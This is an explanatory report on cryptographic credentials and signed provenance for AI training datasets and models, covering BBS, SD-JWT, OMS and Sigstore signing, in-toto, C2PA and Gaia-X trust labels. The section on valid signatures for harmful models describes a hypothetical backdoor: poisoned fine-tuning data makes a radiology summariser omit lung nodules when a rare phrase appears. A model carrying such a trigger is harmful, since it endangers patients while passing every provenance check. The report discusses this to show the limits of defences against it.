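A second hospital receives points made with a different *r*₁ and *r*₂. Every signature the collector has made could have produced any given pair *A*′ and *D* with some choice of random numbers, so the proofs contain nothing that two hospitals could match. Even the collector, which knows *x* and may have kept every signature, can't tell from the proof which signature the developer used.

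### Where BBS stands in 2026

W3C has finished its specification for securing credentials with SD-JWT, but its suite for BBS is still a Candidate Recommendation, pending the IETF specification.

The Crypto Forum Research Group, which works alongside the IETF, is responsible for that specification. According to W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025), Greg Bernstein, who works on the W3C suite, reported that BBS had passed an expert review and that its authors were aiming for last call, the final round of comments. Ten months later, according to W3C's *CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), he called the core stable but said the group should have finished it a year or two earlier. Another draft, number 13, was announced on the IETF mailing list on 13 October 2026. A collector that wants to issue dataset credentials with hideable claims now would probably do better to choose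 SD-JWT.

### What unlinkability is worth for a dataset

Looker and colleagues promise unlinkability only for the proof itself, and the claims the developer shows can still identify the credential. The clearest example is the dataset's digest. If two hospitals both see 7c1e 09fa … b940, they know they are looking at the same release of the same collection, whichever signature scheme the collector used. The developer could hide the digest, but then a hospital could not tell which collection the consent claim was about, or connect that claim to the developer's statement that it trained the model on the dataset with digest *d*. A binding conflicts directly with unlinkability because it has to identify one particular object.

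Other entries in the sample credential have the same effect. The position in the revocation list, 71,406, is unique, and the hospital needs it to check whether the collector has revoked the credential. An exact expiry date or a signing key that the collector uses for only one customer also narrows the search. If the collector has issued only a dozen credentials, the wording of the licence may be enough.

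Additional proofs could overcome some of these limits. Looker and colleagues mention a proof that a hidden revocation number is not among the revoked ones. A proof that two hidden values are equal could show that the dataset's credential and the model's credential contain the same digest, without revealing it. But W3C's current suite does not include such proofs.

Unlinkability probably matters little here anyway. The hospital knows which firm is selling it the software, and might be glad to learn that another hospital had checked the same dataset. The developer mainly wants to protect trade secrets, and SD-JWT does that about as well as BBS.

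Unlinkability matters much more for the people who worked on the dataset, such as the radiologists whose work history AI Scrutineer's bills of materials could expose. With BBS, a radiologist could prove to each project that a medical council had registered her, and nobody could use the proofs to connect the projects. A project might still need to know that five sets of labels came from five different radiologists. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) are developing an extension, *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, for verifiers that need to recognise repeat presentations.

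### Leaving out unfavourable claims

Selective disclosure also lets the developer hide a defect that the hospital needs to know about. Suppose the collector discovers the 900 images of children mislabelled as healthy adults and issues a new credential with a claim that lists them as a known defect. The developer can show the consent and licence claims and leave this one out. Every check still succeeds, and the hospital sees only one more unexplained digest, which could be a decoy.

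Fett and colleagues allow the holder to send any subset of the hideable claims and leave the verifier to check that every claim it considers necessary is there. So the hospital could reject any credential that does not show "known defects", but only if it knows that such a claim exists and what this particular collector calls it. The collector would also have to include the claim in every credential, with the value "none known" where appropriate. Otherwise a developer whose dataset has no known defects could not meet the requirement.

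A better solution is for the collector to make the claim impossible to hide. In SD-JWT, the issuer decides which claims the holder may hide and writes the others as readable text. Fett and colleagues already forbid issuers to let holders hide anything a verifier needs to judge validity, such as the expiry date. In BBS, the collector can do this by putting the claim in the header. But the collector's customer is the developer, who would presumably prefer to be able to hide the defects, so pressure to show them would have to come from hospitals or regulators.

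BBS makes omissions somewhat easier to spot, because the verifier learns how many claims the issuer signed and the positions of the disclosed ones. If the collector always lists known defects as the seventh claim, the hospital can tell when the developer has withheld them. Neither scheme helps if the defects are in a separate credential, such as an auditor's report, because the developer can choose not to present that credential.

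### Proving that there are at least 10,000 patients

The hospital might not need the exact patient count if it knew that the number was at least 10,000. With SD-JWT, the collector would have to anticipate this and sign extra claims, such as "at least 5,000 patients" and "at least 10,000 patients", which the developer could show without revealing the exact count. This method is crude, but it works today and may be enough for a few obvious thresholds.

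With BBS, the developer could instead add a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within certain limits. For this, the collector has to sign the number 11,862 itself. BBS normally hashes each claim first, and the hash of 11,862 has no useful relation to 10,000. The developer then publishes a commitment

*C* = *m*₄*G* + *ρH*

where *G* and *H* are public points and *ρ* is random, and proves that *C* contains the same *m*₄ as the signed credential. Anyone can subtract 10,000*G* from *C*, which leaves a commitment to *v* = *m*₄ − 10,000 = 1,862.

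The developer still has to show that *v* is not negative. One simple way is to commit to its binary digits, 11101000110, and prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up *v*. If the proof allows 20 digits, *v* must lie between 0 and 1,048,575. If the dataset had only 9,000 patients, *v* would be −1,000. The arithmetic wraps around at a 255-bit prime, so −1,000 becomes an enormous number that doesn't fit into 20 digits.

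*JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a credential format with commitments of this kind, to which a developer could attach such proofs. W3C's suite is further from supporting them because it treats each whole statement, such as "the collection has 11,862 patients", as one message, so the number is not available separately. At the January meeting, Manu Sporny suggested that the group could add finer-grained proofs later, since it was already short of people to write implementations. Stephen Curran thought that "if it isn't in there now it won't ever be." Curran may well be right, given how long the basic version has taken.

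A range proof also shows only that the number the collector signed falls within the range. If the collector counted patients twice because they had visited two clinics, the proof is still valid. Checking the count without trusting the collector would require a proof computed over the data itself, as in ZkAudit.

### Credentials that have to outlast their signatures

A dispute about consent could arise long after the collector signed the credential. By then, someone may have a quantum computer powerful enough to find *x* from the public key *W*, which would let them sign anything in the collector's name, including a consent claim dated 2026. Looker and colleagues acknowledge that BBS signatures would not withstand such an attack. SD-JWT has the same weakness when the issuer uses today's elliptic-curve signatures, but the issuer can switch to a quantum-resistant signature and keep the rest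 of the format.

The hidden claims in a BBS presentation are safer. For every possible patient count, there are random numbers that would have produced the same proof, so no amount of computing can reveal the true count from it. This protection does not extend to the original signature, which the developer has to keep private. But secrecy is the less useful half of the guarantee for a dataset record, because an investigator in 2040 will probably care more about whether the collector really signed the consent claim than about whether the clinic names are still secret.

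W3C is drafting two specifications that address forgery, one of which would define quantum-resistant signatures for new credentials. According to W3C's January minutes, that draft covered four signature methods, which the group considered too many, and work had stalled because nobody was available to edit it. The group also planned to reorganise its specifications so that selective disclosure would work with the new signatures. Holders could then hide claims, but presentations would presumably be linkable again, because the holder would be showing material the issuer had signed directly.

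The other draft, on forgery defence, covers credentials already in circulation. It uses the published list of fingerprints that Alkhraishi and colleagues describe. If the collector publishes its list in 2026, a forger in 2040 can produce a perfect signature but can't insert a fingerprint into copies of the list that other people saved years before. This works only if somebody kept such a copy or fixed its date by a method that a quantum computer can't break. Otherwise the forger could replace the list too.

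The hospital also has to keep its own evidence. Fett and colleagues advise verifiers to delete credentials after checking them, because stored credentials can expose people's private data, but they allow exceptions for legal audits. A credential for a medical dataset seems to justify an exception. Even then, the hospital's copy may not be enough. If each fingerprint covers a whole credential, an investigator can't compute it from a presentation that omits the clinics and the patient count, and would need the complete original from the developer or the collector.

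## Signed records for model files and training runs

Several companies now sign the model files they publish. Instead of W3C credentials, they use formats developed for software packages, where an attacker who alters a popular download can reach thousands of users. These formats cannot hide individual claims as SD-JWT does, but they tie every claim to a digest, unlike AI Scrutineer's bill of materials.

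Suppose the hospital also wants a language model that drafts summaries of radiology reports on its own computers. It hires a contractor, who starts with IBM's Granite 4.0, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The contractor gets it from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, trains it further on the hospital's old reports, compresses it and delivers the result. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 weights on Hugging Face, so the contractor can at least check that the starting weights are the ones IBM released.

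### One signature for a folder of files

A large language model usually comes as a folder containing several large weight files, configuration files, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, warns that separate signatures on these files could get out of sync. It recommends a single signature over a manifest, which lists all the files with their digests.

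*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for such manifests on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation. The signer's software hashes each file, lists the file paths with their digests, signs the list and saves it as a separate file, often named model.sig, leaving the model files unchanged. To verify the model, the contractor's software checks the signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list. An extra file can also make the check fail, so IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to make sure they have not added any.

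A list of digests also saves time, because a computer can hash many files at once. If the folder holds the same weights in two formats, the contractor can check just the format it needs.

It no longer matters where the contractor got the files, because neither Hugging Face nor an intruder could alter Granite without invalidating IBM's signature. But an intruder could alter the model and delete the signature, and a contractor who did not expect a signature would not notice.

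### Short-lived certificates and a public log

The contractor still needs to know that the key behind the signature belongs to IBM. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign without keeping a long-term key. For Granite 4.2 and earlier versions, someone at IBM logs in to the company's own login service as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. The signing software creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that address and expires after ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, enters the signature in a public log and deletes the private key. This leaves no private key to steal, but a thief could still steal the login.

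The certificate has expired by the time the contractor checks the model, but the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature file contains the certificate, the entry's number and time, and a proof that the entry is in the log. The log is a tree of hashes, so changing an old entry would also change the hash at the top.

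If someone steals the Granite login and signs an altered model, the log will contain an entry that IBM did not make, and IBM can find it. But IBM could itself sign two different models under one name and give them to different customers, so Google's (2025) claim that any user would get exactly the same model seems too strong. The log would contain evidence of this, but someone would have to look for it.

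Anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the contractor has to specify which address and login service it expects. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both.

OMS also works with ordinary keys and certificates, which the two companies that sign most visibly now use. From Granite 5.0, IBM uses certificates that lead back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate company, and asks users to compare three fingerprints with the ones on its website. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the chipmaker's certificate from the same online catalogue that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace both the certificate and the models, as with the forged download package that Barclay and colleagues described in 2020, but a customer who had saved the certificate earlier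 would notice. Neither company's method adds an entry to Sigstore's public log.

### Statements about training

IBM's signature on the manifest shows that IBM released these files. A publisher can use in-toto, an open format for statements about software, to make a signed claim about how it produced them. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists one or more files with their digests, and a predicate, which contains the claims. The statement and its signature go into an envelope, which is bundled with the certificate and the log proof. *Sentry* (2025) uses this structure to sign datasets as well as models. The software developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that an OMS signature is itself an in-toto statement, and that training records and bills of materials can use the same wrapping with different predicates.

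One such predicate comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of graded requirements for building software securely. The predicate records which system ran which instructions on which inputs. For a model, the statement might be that a certain training service ran code *c* on the dataset with digest *d* and produced the weights with digest *e*. CoSAI ends its templates for all such claims with the words "as attested by identity A", which makes clear that each claim is the signer's assertion. If the training service signs automatically, a dishonest employee has to tamper with the service as well as the model, which is harder than editing a document.

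CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could replace it before publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signature would cover such a replacement. NVIDIA's catalogue also shows a "Signed" badge on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers can use the badge to confirm that they have the files NVIDIA released, but not that Meta's training produced them.

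With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes test a provenance claim by rebuilding the package from its source code. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried this in a study of 34,005 packages from four registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. Depending on the registry, 53–87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published package, apart from differences that do not affect the code, such as timestamps. Signed provenance helped the researchers find the right source code but did not give complete instructions for rebuilding the package. Hardly any users could test a claim about a large model's training by repeating the training.

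### Bills of materials in CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main industry formats for software bills of materials. A publisher can use either to write a machine-readable list of the base model, training data, licence and known limitations, then sign the list as an in-toto statement.

Most publishers do not supply enough information to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2,942,466 public models they found on Hugging Face. They used a program that turns each model's public page into a CycloneDX list and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54.31, which is generous because every model received 20 points for basics such as the list's own serial number. The part that covers training data, limitations and ethical considerations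 was on average only 19.5% complete.

About 73% of the lists named a licence and 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions had real content. The score measures only whether a field has an entry, so a publisher who entered the wrong dataset would score higher than one who left the field blank.

### How these records differ from W3C credentials

In-toto statements and W3C credentials are both signed sets of claims about a subject, and in both the verifier has to decide which issuers to trust. For Granite's signature, IBM is the issuer and the contractor is a verifier. Hugging Face stores the record, but anyone with the files can present it to a verifier.

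| | W3C credential | Signed in-toto statement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies its subject by | Any identifier, with a digest if the issuer adds one | Digest |
| Usual way to identify the signer | DID | Certificate, known key or Sigstore login |
| Hiding some claims | Possible with SD-JWT or BBS | Not part of the format |
| Withdrawing a claim | Status list | Not part of the format |

The last row could matter most to the hospital. If IBM discovered a serious fault in Granite's training data, the hospital would have to rely on an announcement to find out. A separate list of withdrawn models could fill this gap, but every user's software would have to check it.

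*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls an ordinary model card "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential". A publisher can include the card among the files in an OMS manifest, which at least links the card to specific weights.

### A gate between download and use

These records help only if somebody acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks every model, dataset and software package before an organisation trains with it or deploys it.

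The gate checks two sets of claims. Training claims cover the run's data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, times and logs. Release claims cover the model's name and digest, its file format, any program code it contains, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. Publishers would sign the training claims as in-toto statements and put the release claims in a CycloneDX list.

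The file format matters because some formats let a model run code on the user's computer as soon as it loads. Pickle, an old format for saving Python data, allows this, while newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The gate blocks the model from loading, scans its files, quarantines it, and records what is missing and how to fix it. If the organisation has a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious software, it can load the model there. The gate then blocks any attempt by the model to contact an outside server.

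The paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on malicious packages, booby-trapped model files and models with hidden behaviour. They will count an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one check. A gate that quarantined every download would score 100% by that measure, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless files will be just as important.

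Results from a simpler gate for ordinary software suggest what to expect. Pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker signed evidence than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that the rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Fourteen of those failures were caused by one security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package, which a maintainer had published by hand. The rule also blocked 7.6% of 997 recently updated packages.

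The rule can detect an attack only if an earlier release had signed evidence, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had such a release. In reconstructions of real attacks, pnpm flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases he reconstructed. A gate for models would probably face the same problem, because honest publishers often omit signed evidence and a capable attacker can often supply it.

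### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite but still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Google built a prototype for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model automatically on upload, under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. This takes almost no effort from the publisher. But Kaggle vouches for the identity, so an intruder who controlled Kaggle could sign in anyone's name, and users would lose OMS's usual protection against a dishonest distributor.

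These examples don't show what share of public models are signed, and a few companies could account for most of the signed ones. In 2024, Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures in four registries, including Hugging Face. Signing was nearly universal only in Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires it. Newer counts cover software packages rather than models.

| What the researchers counted | Share with signed evidence |
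|---|---|
| Latest release of each package in four registries (Solarin and colleagues) | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| npm packages with frequent releases, any release (Santos-Grueiro) | 43% |
| PyPI packages with frequent releases, any release (Santos-Grueiro) | 40% |

PyPI is the main registry for Python, and both studies include it and npm. The figures differ so much because Santos-Grueiro's samples favour active projects that publish automatically, and a package counts as signed if it has even one signed release. The lower figures are a better guide to a typical package.

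Automation makes a large difference elsewhere too. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) reports valid signatures on a third of 869,437 code changes. The share fell to 9.65% when the researchers excluded changes made by bots and those that GitHub signs itself. Automated systems probably also produced most of the 46 million signatures that Sigstore reported for its first 13 months, a figure cited in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).

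Much less is known about how many people check signed records. IBM's users have to install a tool and type a command. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models automatically compares checksums, which catches damaged downloads, but customers have to check the signature themselves. For software packages, Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn on pnpm's rule, 994 of which make an exception for the semver fix. The 4,516 repositories are a tiny fraction of the projects that use npm, although the count excludes private projects.

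### Fine-tuning, quantizing and merging

The contractor verifies IBM's signature on Granite and trains the model on the hospital's reports. Training changes the weights, so they have a new digest and IBM's signature no longer applies. The contractor then quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the hospital can run it on cheaper computers. In a simple version, the software replaces a weight *w* with the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, where *s* is a fixed step. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12. Quantizing changes the digest completely, even though the model's summaries may hardly change.

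CoSAI proposes that whoever alters the model sign the result and link it to what came before. The hospital would then receive a chain of claims.

| Model | Digest | Signed by | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | *e*₁ | IBM | IBM released these files |
| Fine-tuned model | *e*₂ | Contractor | Made from *e*₁ and the reports with digest *d* |
| Quantized model | *e*₃ | Contractor | Made from *e*₂ with a named tool and settings |

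The hospital can check some links itself. If it also gets the fine-tuned model, it can usually quantize that model with the same tool and see whether it obtains *e*₃. Merging, in which a developer combines two models, often by averaging their weights, is similarly easy to repeat for anyone who has both originals. Fine-tuning is harder to check because a repeated training run may not reproduce the weights exactly.

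Few published models come with the information needed to build even an unsigned chain of records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% list a base model and 7.1% list their training datasets.

C2PA, an industry coalition whose Content Credentials record the origin and editing of photographs and videos, offers a format for such chains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. In this format, a fine-tuned model has two "ingredients", the base model and the new training data, each with its own digest and possibly its own credential. An intermediate version saved during training lists the previous version and the dataset. The guidance also covers LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are useless without the base model. A publisher can describe an adapter as a fine-tuned model or as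 one of two models working together, but C2PA has no guidance yet on recording the second arrangement.

### Datasets that change under their credentials

C2PA took its approach from VAMP, a proposal for protecting training data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) introduced VAMP by extending a Microsoft system for authenticating news media to machine learning. The dataset's creator signs a manifest with digests of the data and labels. The developer checks the data and labels against those digests before training, then signs a manifest for the finished model. Copies of the manifests go into a ledger that returns a receipt, so users can later confirm that nobody has altered a manifest. For large datasets, VAMP hashes fixed-size chunks so the developer can check each one as it arrives.

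Stokes and colleagues present this as a way to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It works against an attacker who tampers with the data after the creator has signed it, but not if the creator had already collected poisoned images from the web.

Some large image datasets consist only of web addresses, so developers have to download the pictures from thousands of different sites. A credential with a digest of the list remains valid when a site's owner replaces a picture, because the list has not changed. Two developers can then train on different images under the same credential. C2PA addresses this by storing a digest of the content beside each address. Its example is a model for finding brain tumours in scans, whose training data is listed as a single archive with an address and a SHA-256 digest. The digest lets a developer detect changed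 content, but not recover the original unless somebody kept a copy.

Apache Sourcelume, a newer open-source project, concentrates on making data records easy to publish and find. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two kinds of record, which a public registry stores at stable addresses. The first gives a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody, and the project has tried it on Mímir, a Danish collection of training text. The second lists the datasets used to train a model, with the amount of text from each. Its publisher must mark the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. In Sourcelume's public sample project, people can watch the software create such a record for a model small enough that its makers can account for all its data.

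Nierbeck and Goodyear state that Sourcelume does not determine whether anyone's claims are true. A publisher could leave out an awkward dataset and still choose "complete". The records make such an omission easier to challenge, because a critic can point to a specific list instead of a vague paragraph in a model card. A complete record is much easier to produce for a tiny model than for one that draws on hundreds of sources, so Mímir is a more useful test in that respect.

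### Valid signatures on harmful models

Suppose a dishonest employee of the contractor adds false examples to the training data so that the model omits lung nodules from its summary of any report that contains a certain rare phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The contractor signs the fine-tuned and quantized models as usual, and every digest in the chain matches. If the hospital tests the model on a thousand ordinary reports, it will probably do well, and a signed claim about its score would be accurate.

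CoSAI concedes that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Tan and colleagues accept that scanning the files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors. They plan to test the gate on backdoored models with insufficient provenance, which it could quarantine because records are missing. The contractor's model has complete records, so the gate would not have that reason to stop it.

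If a radiologist later noticed the missing nodules, investigators could use the chain to test each signed version in turn, find that the fault first appeared in *e*₂, and examine the training data behind *d*. CoSAI also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is hard to believe, because the contractor's signature would be the hospital's best evidence that the contractor supplied the faulty model.

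## Gaia-X and the question of who may issue credentials

The contractor can accept IBM's signature on Granite because IBM is well known, but a small imaging firm that signs a consent claim lacks that advantage. A verifier can rely on a signature only as far as it has reason to trust the signer, so a system with many little-known issuers needs a way to establish which issuers to trust for which claims.

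Data spaces regularly face the question of who may issue credentials. A data space is a group of organisations that share data under common rules, usually directly rather than through a central platform. Gaia-X, an association based in Brussels, writes rules for data spaces in Europe and beyond. According to InfoQ's *European Initiative for Data Sovereignty Released a Trust Framework* (2026), Gaia-X brings together industry, academia and politics, and produces specifications, compliance labels and open-source software. It uses W3C credentials to describe the participants in a data space, the services they offer and the data they share.

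### From registration to label

The current rules are in the Compliance Document, which Gaia-X (2024) introduced under that name in June 2024 and updated to version 3.0.0 in May 2026. Suppose the collector wants to offer its X-ray collection in a health data space, where the developer could license it.

To establish its identity, the collector first obtains a certificate from an approved trust service provider, which checks details such as a customer's business registration and address before tying a key to its name. The collector then publishes the key under a did:web identifier. The provider's check fills a gap in did:web, which doesn't itself verify the company behind a domain.

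Next, the collector signs one credential with its company details and another in which it accepts Gaia-X's terms. It gets a third from a clearing house, an online service that runs Gaia-X's checking software. The clearing house looks up the collector's registration number in an official database, such as the EU's register of VAT numbers, and signs the result. The collector puts the three credentials into a presentation and submits it to a clearing house. If the checks succeed, the collector is a compliant participant.

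It can then describe the X-ray collection as a data product. It states the licence in ODRL, a language for permissions and prohibitions that software can read, and declares that it has legal authorisation from everyone who produced the data. If it refers to an outside document, such as a contract with a clinic, it includes the document's digest. The clearing house confirms that the required information is present and issues its own credential, either for Standard Compliance, which is the minimum, or for one of three labels.

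| | Standard Compliance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration with automatic checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data protection under EU law | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to include the data in the product | Declared | Declared | Certified | Certified |
| Outside assessor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's headquarters in the EU | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes |

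Gaia-X states that clearing houses do not verify the content of the documents a provider refers to, so the automatic checks would not detect it if the collector linked to a contract that allows only research and declared that it may sell the images for commercial training. Like AI Scrutineer's bill of materials, the label also has no required field for a digest of the data, so it would remain valid if the collector replaced the images.

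### What outside assessors confirm

For Levels 2 and 3, some criteria require a certificate from a conformity assessment body (CAB), an outside assessor accredited for a particular standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security. Gaia-X's *Compliance Document Marketing Summary 2024* (2024) distinguishes the provider's signed statement, "I hereby declare that...", from the assessor's, "I, CAB, attest that...". The clearing house checks only that the assessor may certify against the standard in question, and does not repeat the assessment.

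A provider can reach the upper levels with fewer outside checks than the table suggests. Some criteria need only a declaration at every level. If Gaia-X has listed fewer than two standards for a criterion, the provider may declare that it complies, even where the rules would otherwise require a certificate. For example, the renewable energy criterion requires certification at Levels 2 and 3, but the only standard listed for it is an industry pact whose members assess themselves.

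The same exception seems to cover the most important claim about the X-rays, that the collector has the right to include them. Gaia-X names no specific scheme for verifying this claim. The only standard it lists is any assessment that verifies whether the authorisation documents are legally valid. So the collector could apparently rely on its own declaration even at Level 3.

The exception is defensible because, without it, nobody could obtain the higher labels until suitable standards existed. The certificate requirement also returns once Gaia-X has recognised two such standards, and users can look up who assessed each claim and the result. The hospital should do this because a Level 3 label does not show which claims an assessor examined.

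### Who keeps the list

Gaia-X lists the trust service providers and assessors it accepts in an online registry, which the clearing houses consult. A central list is easy to check, and it is clear who is responsible for it. But whoever controls the list can shut out a competitor or give in to pressure. In the AI Now Institute's *Why Europe’s Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, an interviewee supports Gaia-X's decision to admit non-European companies but says its mistake was letting lobbies remove or weaken requirements.

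One alternative is a chain of accreditation, in which a national authority accredits assessors and the assessors certify companies. Gaia-X relies on such chains for most of its registry. It did not have to examine the 501 bodies worldwide that could certify against ISO 27001 in mid-2024, because it accepts any assessor accredited under the standard's own system. But the arrangement depends on someone maintaining each list. The German agency behind C5, a security standard for cloud services, does not publish a list of auditors, so Gaia-X had to look elsewhere and found eight.

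The risk of error also grows with the length of the chain. If each of three links has an independent 5% chance of recognising someone it should not, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%. Accreditation is limited in scope, so an ISO 27001 auditor may be excellent at finding weak passwords but know nothing about whether patients agreed to the use of their X-rays.

The hospital could instead trust collectors that other hospitals have used and recommend. Peer reputation needs no central authority and can cover claims for which no accreditation exists. But a new collector would have no reputation, however careful it was, and a dishonest one could register twenty domains and recommend itself from each. Peers also know only what they have experienced. Another hospital can report that a collector's images were sharp and well labelled, but it probably knows no more than anyone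 else about whether the patients consented.

### W3C's Recognized Entities draft

If lists of issuers had a common format, the hospital could pick from several lists, and its software could read them all. W3C published a first draft of such a format in May 2026 and announced it in *First Public Working Draft*.

*Recognized Entities v1.0* (Johnson Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, version of September 2026) defines a credential in which one party lists others that it recognises. An entry can name an action, such as issuing credentials, and give its start and end dates. It can also point to a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields those credentials must contain. A government, a trade association or a single person can publish a list, and the verifier decides which publishers to trust.

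Suppose the hospital trusts only the health ministry and receives the collector's credential. The collector is not the ministry, so the software looks for a recognizedIn field, which leads to a list published by an association of imaging firms. The software checks the list's signature and dates and confirms that it includes the collector's identifier. The hospital doesn't trust the association either, so the software follows the association's own recognizedIn field to the ministry's list and repeats the checks. The search ends there because the hospital trusts the ministry. It would have failed if the software had run out of links or exceeded a maximum number of steps first.

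As with revocation lists, the developer can send both lists with the credential, so the association does not learn whom the hospital is checking. But an old copy could include a collector the association has since expelled, so a cautious hospital would fetch a current copy.

This procedure confirms that the collector is on the association's list, but not what the association recognises it for. If the association lists every firm that pays its membership fee, the collector passes even if nobody has looked at its consent forms. The draft has a second procedure, which starts from the issuer's identifier and does check the action and the schema. But a schema can only establish that the consent field is present and filled in properly.

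In its review, W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), W3C's architecture group asked for the draft to distinguish clearly between recognising that an organisation exists and recognising that it is authorised to do something. It also wanted limits on the time and computing power that a search through slow or oversized lists can use. The group closed its review in November 2026 as "satisfied with concerns". Sporny, one of the draft's authors, agreed to address these points and said the working group planned to advance the draft to Candidate Recommendation in early December.

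Johnson Jeyakumar's group also anticipates abuse by list publishers. The first successful list in a field could become the only one that verifiers check, and its publisher could then refuse to register competitors. The format allows rival lists, but verifiers don't have to use them.

The draft's most relevant example for Gaia-X is a certificate that accompanies an exported product. The importing country's authority doesn't know the laboratory that tested the product, but it can find a credential in which the exporting country's accreditation authority recognises the laboratory. The same method would work for an assessor of datasets, once an accreditation authority had decided what such an assessor must be able to do.

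### When two issuers use the same words

Even a recognised issuer can use a term in an unexpected sense. "Ethically sourced", like "consent", is open to interpretation. One collector might mean that an ethics committee approved the project, while another might mean that it paid fair wages to the people who labelled the images.

In W3C's format, each term maps to a web address where its publisher can define it. The hospital's software can compare these addresses, but it cannot determine what each of the two collectors meant by "yes". If they use different addresses, the software treats their claims as unrelated, even if the definitions agree. If they use the same address, it treats the claims as equivalent, even if one collector never read the definition.

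Gaia-X maintains a shared vocabulary, which it calls an ontology, that works well for facts that already have standard codes. For example, a provider states the law that governs its contracts as a country code, and software can easily compare two country codes. "Legal authorisation" is much less precise, and a clinic's lawyer and a collector's lawyer could disagree about whether a given form provides it.

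Replacing broad claims with narrower ones would help. The collector could replace "ethically sourced: yes" with the name of the ethics committee, the date and number of its decision, and a digest of the consent form that patients signed. Two hospitals might still disagree about whether the collection was ethical, but they would be judging the same facts.

Gaia-X uses the W3C's credential format but means something different by "verification". It follows an ISO standard in which validation confirms that a claim is plausible, and verification confirms with objective evidence that it is true. Verification in the W3C format does not extend to the truth of the claims, so a "verified" claim is much stronger in Gaia-X's vocabulary. Flanagan (2026), who co-chairs an IETF group working on these credentials, notes in *SPICE* that standards communities have developed overlapping models, formats and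 terms, and recalls how hard it was to agree even on what to call the credentials.

### How much Gaia-X is used

Gaia-X started slowly. Its service catalogue was empty until late 2022, according to Forrester's *Gaia-X Is Back, But Only Adoption Will Signal Success*. That December, it announced its first clearing house and demonstrated more than 170 service descriptions from members that were ready to seek compliance.

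In slides for a May 2025 event, Gaia-X (2025) named two data spaces as successes: Catena-X, for the car industry, and EONA-X, for travel and transport. A month later, Gaia-X (2025) still listed putting Levels 2 and 3 into operation among its priorities. "From Complexity to Credential" (Gaia-X, 2026), an article in the June 2026 issue of its magazine, presented a "Credential Wizard" to simplify the steps for becoming a participant, which suggests that many companies had found those steps difficult.

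Counts of valid credentials and of credential checks are harder to find than signs of general interest. Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026) reports that 400 people attended the association's summit in November 2026, but people can attend without using a label. Catena-X's success is also weak evidence for the credentials, because car makers and their suppliers have strong business reasons to exchange data and might have done so with another identification system.

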